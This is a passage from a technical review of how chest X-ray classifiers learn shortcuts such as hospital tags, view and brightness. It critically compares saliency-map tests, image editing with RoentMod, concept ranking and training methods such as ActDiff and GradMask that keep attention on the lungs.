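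Retraining the network on masked images makes them familiar, but it also lets the network use the mask's outline as a cue. A network can learn from a lung-shaped hole even with every lung pixel gone, because the hole shows the size of the lungs, the width of the heart between them and perhaps a lower edge cut short by fluid. Sadre and colleagues and Sourget and colleagues both used rectangles for this reason. Rectangles hide the shape of the lungs but not their overall size and position, and they cover more of the surrounding anatomy. Identical rectangles in every image would reveal nothing about the individual patient, but they would cover too much in some images and too little in others.

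### Editing in a realistic finding

*RoentMod* changes what an X-ray shows without leaving black areas. It builds on RoentGen, an image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR to produce X-rays from text descriptions. RoentGen normally starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. RoentMod instead adds a limited amount of noise to a real X-ray, and the generator removes it, guided by a prompt such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). A strength setting controls how much the image can change, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the maximum), and the team chose 0.4. The result should show the same patient with a new disease.

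Two readers each examined 400 edited images and judged 93% of the 800 realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% of the images edited for pneumonia and in up to 99% of those edited for a hernia or a lung mass. Edits for emphysema and lung nodules succeeded less often, so the team dropped these two and continued with six findings. The readers saw no unedited X-rays, which may have led them to overrate the realism of the edited ones.

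The edits were less selective than this suggests. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes edema. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings.

#### Testing existing models

The team added one of six diseases at a time to X-rays with no findings and recorded how four public models' outputs for all six diseases changed. To make the models comparable, they converted each output to its percentile among that model's outputs for the whole collection. If a model recognises each disease by its own signs, adding a lung mass should raise the output for a mass and not change the output for a hernia.

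All four models reacted to diseases other than the one they were predicting. In Ark+, which was otherwise the least affected, a lung mass raised the outputs for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. ElixrB, a model from Google, reacted most strongly when predicting pneumonia or edema, with increases of 58 to 75 points. The models seem to have partly learned that ill patients tend to have several conditions at once. Saliency maps would have difficulty exposing this shortcut because the models are relying on a real disease, often in the lungs, but not the one they are predicting.

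Some of the increases were probably correct, however. If the generator enlarged the heart while adding pneumonia, the model's output for an enlarged heart should rise. The readers' counts allow a rough correction for this, but they don't cover changes too faint for a person to see. The test also compares real images with generated ones, so a model might respond to traces left by the generator. Passing the original X-ray through the generator with a prompt for a normal chest would be a useful control, much like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped alongside the markers.

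#### Training with edited images

The team then trained a new network on 65,315 real images from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 synthetic ones. Because an edit could introduce other diseases, the team labelled each unrequested finding with the rate at which the readers had seen it, instead of zero. An image could, for example, be labelled 40% likely to show an enlarged heart. The table compares the new network's AUROC with that of a public network trained only on real ChestX-ray14 images.

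| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | no label |
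| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The gains are large on ChestX-ray14 but mostly small on the other collections, except for hernia. Detection of lung masses became slightly worse on two collections. MIMIC-CXR is not a fully external test, because the generator was trained on it. The two networks came from different training runs with different recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edited images. Isolating it would require training the same network again without those images.

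When the stress test was repeated, the new network reacted much less to unrelated diseases. It still predicted pneumonia too often after a mass was added, and an enlarged heart too often after edema was added. It also tended to give too low an output for one disease when another was present, probably because each edit was meant to add only one. The team suggests adding several diseases to the same image, which would also make the images more like those of real patients.

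## Tests with an artificial shortcut added to the images

Researchers don't know for certain what a classifier trained on ordinary hospital images relies on, so they can't tell whether its saliency map is correct. To test the maps, they add a shortcut to the images, such as a hospital tag stamped on most of the X-rays that show an enlarged heart. Because they know where the tag is and can measure how much the classifier depends on it, they can check whether the map highlights it.

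### Stamping a mark and confirming that the network uses it

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small example with photographs. In the training data, a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in one corner goes with the label "automobile". The trained network was 98% accurate when the square was present and 63% accurate when it was missing, so it clearly relied on the square. On images with the square, the highest point of the input gradient fell inside it 96% of the time, and that of Grad-CAM 100% of the time. On images without the square, the highest point fell in the same area 56% and 92% of the time. The absence of the square can also be evidence, but a person who saw only those images would see a bright spot over an empty corner.

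The removal test matters because a network can ignore a mark that predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. A network trained on it performed well when shown the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so a correct map would not necessarily highlight the background.

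Their remedy is to spoil the labels before adding the mark. They keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy of any network that ignores the mark to

*p*\* = max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

Researchers then add the mark according to the new labels. At *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, so a network that scores 95% can only have used the mark. This makes the test less realistic, because the network can't learn signs of disease from random labels, whereas a real classifier probably uses both the disease and the shortcut.

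Researchers can also create a shortcut without drawing a mark on the images, as Viviano and colleagues did by choosing which hospital or view supplied the ill patients.

### Tags, lines and obstructions on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. They added one of three marks to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and to none of the negative ones. The marks were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those caused by foreign material in the X-ray machine, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image, which many real CheXpert images have. The test images had the mark in the same proportion. The AUROC therefore rose with the proportion of positive images that were marked, almost to 1 when all of them were, and did not reveal the networks'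 reliance on the mark.

The team applied five methods to a ResNet50: Grad-CAM, LIME, Guided Backpropagation, Gifsplanation and a version of SHAP that switches groups of neighbouring pixels on and off. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the input, discarding negative values at each layer on the way back. Gifsplanation uses an image generator to alter the X-ray until the prediction changes. The team also tested Attri-Net, a separate classifier that draws a map for each disease and then predicts from the maps alone.

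The main score, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the mark's pixels that are among the top 10% of the map's pixels. A random map would score about 0.1. The highest possible score depends on the size of the mark. For example, an obstruction that covers 20% of the image cannot score above 0.5. A second score is the correlation between the maps of the same X-ray with and without the mark, which should be low if the mark determines the prediction. Both scores use at most 100 images, and only those whose predicted class changes when the mark is added or removed.

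SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. SHAP worked very well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of its pixel groups and a long thin line doesn't. Only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way a person could recognise. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation had about the same sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the shortcut.

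That last comparison is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it appears. Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of zero for the network trained without marks, but they score it only on images where the mark changed its prediction. A faithful map should highlight the mark in those images because it did affect the prediction, perhaps because it was unfamiliar or the patient was a borderline case. Some results for the 100% condition are also missing because no image changed class, which is odd because that network should depend on the mark most.

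Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. Their results support this for a mark whose position is already known, because their scoring program used that position. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have this information.

### When the user does not know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial shortcuts to three image datasets. The datasets were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a visible tag (the letters "MGH" on the hand X-rays), vertical stripes, or a slight background blur to one class in each dataset.

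They measured reliance with a spurious score. Take the images without the mark that the network does not assign to the marked class *j*. The score is the share of them that move to class *j* when the mark is added:

*SC* = P(*f*(*x* with mark) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*)

Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the mark, and those that scored below 0.1 for every mark and class counted as normal. The team trained five networks with different seeds for each condition and compared maps using the similarity index SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. In the table of results for hand X-rays, SmoothGrad is the input gradient averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image, and the "ideal map" marks only the added signal.

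| Maps compared | Signal | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network and ideal map | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Reliant network and ideal map | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal network and ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal network, images without the signal | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
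| Reliant and normal network, images without the signal | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag but not the blur, and they also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For the input gradient, the network that relied on the tag scored 0.65 and the normal network scored 0.56, a small difference. On the dog photographs, the network that relied on the tag scored lower than the normal one, at 0.71 versus 0.76. A bright tag on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

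The last two rows simulate a developer who has only images without the signal. High similarity there would mean that the reliant network's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning, but the similarity is low for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. The comparison lacks the similarity between two normal networks with different seeds. Without it, 0.37 could reflect either the shortcut or ordinary variation between training runs.

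The blur result also needs some caution. An appendix table lists blur scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the hand X-ray networks, apparently from the same comparison with the ideal map, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ from that result.

#### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team randomly split participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influence rankings, or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept, such as "tag", that the user supplies as example images. Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

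| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed users of TCAV rejected the faulty network. Maps lowered the uninformed users' rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and users can hesitate without having found the shortcut. The participants looked at images of dogs and weren't radiologists. Radiologists might notice a strange map of a hand or chest more readily, or might trust it more.

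TCAV has a similar weakness. It detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, but when users did not test for the tag, the scores for the bones of the hand and wrist did not show that the model was using it. TCAV missed the blur even when users tested for it.

The team recommends confirming a suspected visible shortcut by computing saliency maps on images that contain it, for the class that it predicts. A map of an X-ray without the tag, or for the wrong class, provides little evidence.

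#### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the maps contain more information than the users found. They trained 100 networks on simple computer-drawn shapes with a planted shortcut and 100 on shapes without one. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single integrated-gradients map whether the network had been trained with the shortcut. They tested this classifier on maps from networks it had not seen, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

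| Shortcut | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Coloured 3D shapes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 98.7% |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that lacked the shortcut and came from classes unrelated to it, where people could see nothing wrong. Cardozo and colleagues also show that SSIM can be a poor measure. In a test with invented maps, pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal, compared with 1.000 for a perfect map.

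This shows that a shortcut can leave traces in the maps. It does not give hospitals a way to detect unknown shortcuts, because the classifier was trained on 140 networks whose shortcut was known. Anyone who could build that training set would already know the shortcut and could test a suspect network directly by adding the mark to images.

### Compact marks and diffuse signals

A small mark is the easiest shortcut for a saliency map to show because all its influence falls on a few pixels. Suppose a tag of 20 by 20 pixels adds 6 units to the class score of an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels. If a saliency method divides the credit evenly, each of the tag's 400 pixels gets 0.015. If a slight increase in brightness over the whole image adds the same 6 units, each of the 50,176 pixels gets 0.00012, about 125 times less.

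If the lung also contains a real white patch that covers 2,000 pixels and contributes 1 unit, each of its pixels gets 0.0005, four times as much as the brightness gives any pixel. The lung patch then has the highest values in the map, although six sevenths of the evidence comes from the brightness. A region score would also make the network appear to concentrate on the chest. If the chest covers 40% of the image, it receives 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 of the 7 units, or 49%, and its enrichment is 1.21.

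Every pixel value in this example is correct, so a better saliency method would not solve the problem. The brightness has an influence everywhere in the image, and a saliency map can only show differences between places. Blur, noise and differences in grey levels between images from different hospitals cause the same problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that saliency methods can also miss sensitivity to geometric transformations.

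Zhou, Booth and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal directly in photographs of birds, which they labeled at random so that the networks had to use the signal. The signals were a watermark, blur, noise, and changes of brightness or hue, each confined to a known region. A correct map would have placed nearly all its attribution in that region, and no method did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. This was 1.7 times the share expected from a uniform map, compared with a possible maximum of 2.5 times. SHAP worked best on watermarks. As training progressed and the networks relied more on the signal, SHAP's attribution to the watermark rose steadily, but the trend was weak or noisy for other methods and signals.

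All the methods were also better at marking a watermark that was present than the place where one was missing. So if only the positive images have a tag, a map of a negative image may not show that the classifier based its decision on the tag's absence.

Maps can help find a diffuse shortcut if researchers ignore location. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) brightened some CheXpert images of enlarged hearts and trained networks on them. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and gives each internal unit a share. Methods that grouped X-rays by how much each unit contributed, regardless of where in the image it was active, found the brightness shift easily. A plot that grouped the units instead did not show it clearly. A person still has to look at a group of X-rays and notice that they are all too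 bright, which is easier for someone who already knows about the change.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

A common defence of saliency maps is that they only need to suggest what might be wrong with a classifier, which an experiment can then test. For example, after their maps highlighted the shoulders, DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in the images to see whether the prediction changed.

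The defence works well against false alarms. If a map wrongly marks a tag, the researcher removes the tag, sees no change in the classifier's output and has lost only a little time. Gradient maps have been found to mark tags that a normal network ignores, but this is tolerable if somebody does the experiment.

When a saliency map misses a shortcut, researchers have no reason to run an experiment that could reveal it. In the tests with planted shortcuts, most misses involved diffuse signals, but the user study suggests that people can also miss visible signals they don't expect. *RoentMod* also notes that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to find a shortcut this way. Maps are therefore a reasonable source of ideas about possible shortcuts, such as tags, wires and borders, but an unremarkable set of maps is poor evidence that a network has no shortcut.

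Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that before developers examine the real network, they train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. For a chest X-ray classifier, I would add that this test needs a diffuse signal as well as a tag, since success with the tag is weak evidence that the method will highlight a diffuse signal.

### Newer models, including those that answer in words

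*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) extends these tests to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered parts of chest X-rays, rather than adding a shortcut, to see which regions changed the answer. The vision-language models' heatmaps failed this test, and no method put more than 22% of its heatmap's total inside the area radiologists had outlined. Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed the same test, so the procedure did not cause the failure.

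One of the models, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. A heatmap of such a model can look sensible even though the image hardly affects its answers. The removal test in the planted-shortcut design helps prevent this mistake, because a model whose answers don't depend on the image won't respond to the tag either.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) used synthetic images in which the correct region was known. The overlap (IoU) with that region was 0.10 for CAM and 0.31 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.87 and 0.91 for two methods that generate an altered image and map the change. This fits the older finding that coarse maps outline regions poorly. But an image generator can learn what distinguishes two classes whether or not a particular classifier uses it, so good overlap is not by itself evidence that the classifier uses a shortcut.

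The older findings generally hold. Compact marks are still easy to find with saliency maps, while diffuse signals still require another method. Vision-language models add the risk that the map is used to explain an answer that did not come from the image.

### Naming the shortcut instead of locating it

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) replace the saliency map with a ranked list of words in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They argue that a map cannot assign "the overall brightness of an image" to particular pixels, and that even when it marks an object, it doesn't show which property of the object matters.

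Their method starts with a few hundred images and thousands of words. A separate model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each word fits each image. For each word *k*, a linear regression then finds the direction **v**ₖ in the internal activations of the model under study that best predicts these scores. Finally, the method measures how much the model's output *S*, such as the log probability of the word "abnormal", would change if the activations **a**ᵢ for image *i* moved slightly in that direction:

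ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(**a**ᵢ) · **v**ₖ

The words with the largest positive and negative values of ψₖ are the candidates. The user doesn't have to suspect any of them beforehand, which addresses the main weakness of TCAV.

Janizek and colleagues tested the ranking on drawings with planted features, such as squares versus circles or striped versus solid bars. They trained OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, with different correlations between feature and label, and measured the true effect of each feature. The ranking scores correlated with the true effects at 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but the ranking failed on left versus right and top versus bottom. Saliency maps are good at showing location, so the two methods complement each other.

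In a harder test, one feature correlated with the negative label in training but with the positive label in the images used for the analysis. The ranking identified the correct direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for correlating words with the model's outputs. This matters for hospitals because a marker may correlate with pneumonia in the local images even though the model ignores it.

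On 400 CheXpert images, half normal and half abnormal, one of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring". The X-rays that fitted it best showed pacemaker wires, electrocardiogram leads and other devices. This is a plausible shortcut, but the team did not edit the wires out to confirm it. They did run editing experiments on skin images, where the words "tattoo" and "purpura" stood for the purple ink doctors use to mark biopsy sites. Adding purple dots to pictures of healthy skin changed the model's predictions as expected. Because the words can be wrong even when the finding is right, a person has to check the images associated with them.

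The method needs the model's gradients, which commercial models usually don't provide. More importantly for X-rays, none of the planted features was a blur, noise or a change in brightness. The method could in principle name a diffuse shortcut, and the skin experiments showed that the model responded to the part of the body in the background. But the tests with planted drawings don't show whether the ranking would identify a hospital's grey levels as a shortcut.

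*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method that both identifies a shortcut and locates it in the image. The method is tested on a pneumothorax classifier trained on data in which every patient with the disease has a chest drain. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the classifier's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, an AI model receives a row of X-rays with the most active patches highlighted and rates the marked structure from 0 (real evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clear shortcut). Its instructions list drains, wires, borders and text as examples of shortcuts, so it is told what to look for, like the informed users in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

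## Models trained to keep their attention on the lungs

If attention outside the lungs makes a classifier fail at new hospitals, training it to keep its attention inside them should reduce the failures. Most methods need a mask of the relevant region for every training image, but not for images of new patients. Their results also test the saliency maps themselves, because if a network's maps move onto the relevant region and its performance at new hospitals doesn't improve, the position of the maps was a poor guide to why it failed.

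### How training can steer attention

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalises a network's input gradients wherever an expert has marked the input as irrelevant. It also uses the penalty without annotations to obtain several classifiers that solve the same task with different decision rules. *GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar penalty to medical images with outlined lesions and reports gains in test accuracy of 1% to 3%.

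GradMask adds one term to the ordinary classification loss *C*. If *m* is the mask, with 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside, and *z*₀ and *z*₁ are the scores for "healthy" and "ill", the total loss is

*L* = *C* + λ ‖(1 − *m*) × ∂|*z*₁ − *z*₀| / ∂*x*‖₂

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squares over all pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Right for the Right Reasons uses the gradient of log *p*₀ + log *p*₁, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the predicted probabilities. With two classes, this gradient equals (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × ∂(*z*₁ − *z*₀)/∂*x*, which is the GradMask gradient multiplied by a weight that shrinks to zero as the two probabilities become equal.

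Both penalties act on the slope of the score. Where the score has levelled off, the slope is close to zero, so the network can keep using a marker and incur almost no penalty.

Viviano and colleagues proposed a method that works on internal activations instead, called activation difference or ActDiff. For each training image *x* they make a second version *x*′ in which the pixels outside the mask are randomly shuffled. The loss is

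*L* = *C* + λ ‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)‖₂

where *h* stands for the features that the network computes just after average pooling. A network can keep this penalty low only if its features stay nearly the same when the surroundings lose their structure. Shuffling preserves the grey values, however, and Dack and Dai found that these alone help to identify a collection.

The team also tested an adversarial version, which trains a second network to distinguish *h*(*x*′) from *h*(*x*) and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable. In the simplest alternative, which they call Masked, the classifier trains only on the shuffled versions and is tested on complete images.

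### Crosses and boxes

Viviano and colleagues started with drawings in which they knew both the correct feature and the shortcut. Each drawing contained one or two crosses, in any position, and the task was to tell how many. In the 500 training images, a small box was always in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and the bottom right if there were two. The validation and test images reversed this rule, so a network that used only the box would have an AUROC of 0.

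The ordinary network learned to use the box and scored 0. ActDiff, the adversarial version and Masked all learned to use the crosses, although the adversarial version was hard to train. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons trained unstably and never reached the best performance, but they kept the networks from depending on the box. Across all training runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses had higher AUROCs.

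The Masked networks were an exception. They generalised well, but their average map still highlighted the box, which had never appeared intact in their training data.

### Enlarged hearts from two hospitals

To create a realistic version of the problem, the team combined X-rays from PadChest and the NIH. In the training set, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. The validation and test sets reversed these proportions. Every set had equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and equal numbers of images from each hospital. A classifier that identified only the hospital would score 0.90 on the training set and 0.10 on the test set.

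The mask in this task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, not an outline of the lungs. For each method, Viviano and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks with different seeds and measured the IoU between the mask and each integrated gradients map. The table gives the averages for this task and for a second one, described below, in which the X-ray view was the shortcut.

| Training method | Hospital task, AUROC | Hospital task, IoU | View task, AUROC | View task, IoU |
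|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The ordinary networks scored 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the team trained and tested them on data in which hospital and disease were unrelated. Their average saliency map showed much more attention to the shoulder when hospital and disease were correlated, which looks like a textbook case of a saliency map revealing a shortcut.

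ActDiff moved attention away from the shoulder. An IoU of 0.33 means about half of the pixels with the highest saliency were inside the circle, and 0.58 means nearly three quarters were. But the AUROC rose by only 0.03, about an eighth of the gap between 0.70 and 0.93. With ten seeds per method and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.03, this rise is 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Masked training had the highest AUROC, yet its average map highlighted the shoulder even more than the map from ordinary training.

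The IoU of the occlusion maps also rose, from 0.41 to 0.62, so ActDiff changed the network and not just the maps. The output depended more on the centre of the image, but most of the damage from the hospital correlation remained, presumably because the images of the heart and lungs inside the circle also differ between the two hospitals in brightness, texture and the patients they show.

### Pneumonia in two views

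The second task used a pneumonia dataset in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the affected areas. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia patients had one view (AP or PA), and in the validation and test sets, 90% had the other. The ordinary networks scored 0.20, far below chance. A classifier that recognised only the view would have scored 0.10 if the healthy patients had the opposite mix of views, so these networks depended mostly on the view. Their average map highlighted the abdomen and shoulders.

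Here ActDiff raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The paper's text mentions a minor increase in IoU at one point, but its table shows a decrease with all three saliency methods, and its conclusion describes the effect on the maps as very negative. GradMask had the best overlap with the boxes, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

All these overlaps are low. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image, randomly chosen pixels would have an IoU of 0.05, the same as the ordinary networks' maps. The maps that scored 0.05 and those that scored 0.02 therefore both mostly missed the pneumonia.

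The ActDiff penalty may also not have caused the improvement in AUROC. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for the best settings with a wider range of λ. On the view task, the selected λ was about 10⁻¹², and the AUROC was 0.71. They suggest that even a tiny λ has a strong effect when the masks are small, but a penalty multiplied by 10⁻¹² seems too small to matter. The improvement may instead have come from the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than that of the ordinary networks, or from the shuffled images, which still passed through the network during training and may have affected its normalisation layers. Whatever the cause, these networks coped far better with the reversal than the ordinary ones, even though their maps looked worse.

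### Why overlap tracked performance only in the drawings

In the drawings, the shortcut was a single box outside the mask, and the crosses were the only other feature a network could use. A network that stopped using the box had to count the crosses, so its saliency map and test score improved together.

Neither condition holds for X-rays. Information about the hospital or the view is present throughout the image, including inside the mask. For example, an AP view enlarges the heart's shadow, which a penalty on the borders can't remove. A network can therefore avoid the penalty by using the same information from inside the mask. Its saliency maps then improve without any gain in performance, as happened with ActDiff on the hospital task.

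Performance can also improve when the maps don't, possibly because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Viviano and colleagues point out that filters learned inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns outside it when the network is given a complete image. A filter for the pale edge of a pneumonia might respond to the edge of a shoulder. The map would then highlight the shoulder, although the network never learned to use it to identify the hospital.

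#### What the methods need in order to work

Training a model to focus on the lungs can also make it perform worse. ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 when hospital and disease were unrelated, with large differences between seeds, and from 0.76 to 0.60 when view and disease were unrelated. Allowing a much smaller penalty weight λ restored performance on the hospital task but not on the view task. GradMask left the scores almost unchanged, at 0.94 and 0.75.

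With masked training, the score fell to 0.50 on the view task without a correlation. Healthy images have no boxes, so these networks may have learned to detect an intact rectangle instead of pneumonia, and that cue is useless when every image is complete.

In the main experiments, the team chose λ on validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images. Most developers have validation images from the same source as their training images, so the team also tried validation images of that kind, fixing λ at 1 and using five seeds.

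| Training method | Hospital task, validation | Hospital task, test | View task, validation | View task, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

The problem doesn't show up in the validation scores, and ActDiff no longer helps on the view task. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validating on images from a different environment, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. But a developer who has such images can measure the problem directly, without a saliency map.

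The researchers qualify their conclusion because they used small datasets with very large shifts between training and test data, all the methods relied on masks, and networks trained the same way varied considerably between seeds. Methods that steer attention without masks might show a closer link between saliency maps and performance. Still, the study establishes that the link can be absent in chest X-rays under conditions made to reveal it.

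### A second network that judges the map

Newer methods act on the coarse class activation map instead of the pixel gradients. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, train a small discriminator network to tell real lung masks from the classifier's maps. The classifier then learns to produce maps that pass for masks. If *H* is the positive part of the map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *D*(*H*) is the discriminator's estimate that *H* is a real mask, the classifier's loss is

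*L* = *C* − 0.5 × log *D*(*H*)

Training alternates between the two networks, and the discriminator is not needed afterwards. The team tested the method on a public collection of normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity images.

| Network | F1, ordinary | F1, guided | Share of map in lungs, ordinary | Share of map in lungs, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1 | 0.849 | 0.869 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
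| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.878 | 0.909 | 0.660 | 0.715 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.675 | 0.730 |

Both measures improved for every network, and the guided DenseNet-121 also changed its answer slightly less often when the team rotated the image (9.8% of the time instead of 11.8%). This study tested something different from the one by Viviano and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. Batchuluun and colleagues had no images from another source, so a network that recognised the origin of an image from its lung tissue would have done well on both measures.

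The F1 scores may also be too high. The team brought each class to 5,000 images by adding flipped, rotated, brightened or blurred copies before splitting the collection in half for training and testing. Viral pneumonia had just 1,345 originals. Unless the team kept copies in the same half as their originals, the test set contained altered versions of training images. This would affect both kinds of training, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes this a weak test of generalisation.

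Batchuluun and colleagues note that for some of the guided network's errors, the map covered only a small part of the lung and missed other important areas. A lung mask can't prevent this, because it doesn't mark the disease and training only requires the map to resemble the lung.

### Training on cropped lungs

Developers can also try to improve a classifier by removing the area around the lungs before training. In *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation*, Azimi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a segmentation network to find the lungs in COVIDx images and cropped each image to a rectangle around them. They trained one network on the crops and another on the complete images to separate normal X-rays from those with pneumonia or COVID-19, then tested each network on both cropped and complete images.

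| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete images | Complete images | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| Complete images | Crops | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.783 |
| Crops | Crops | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Crops | Complete images | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.974 |

Cropping did not improve accuracy when the test images were prepared in the same way as the training images. Azimi and colleagues prefer the network trained on crops because it lost less accuracy when they tested each network on the other's type of image. They infer that the network trained on uncropped images had used irrelevant regions. This is possible, but cropping also magnifies the lungs, and the change in scale could explain some of the loss. The networks also erred in opposite directions, with one classifying too many patients as ill and the other too few, so part of the loss may only reflect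 a decision threshold that no longer suited the images. Azimi and colleagues could have shown how much by reporting the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

For two abnormal X-rays, the network trained on complete images gave the right answer and its Grad-CAM map highlighted the spine, while the network trained on crops gave the wrong answer and its map highlighted the lungs. Azimi and colleagues count this in favour of the second network. A right answer based on the spine is no reason to prefer the first network, but a map on the lungs is only weak support for the second when its answers are wrong. Other teams could also predict the labels in COVIDx, the collection used here, from only the region inside the lung outline or only the region outside it, so attention to the lungs is little evidence that a network detected disease.

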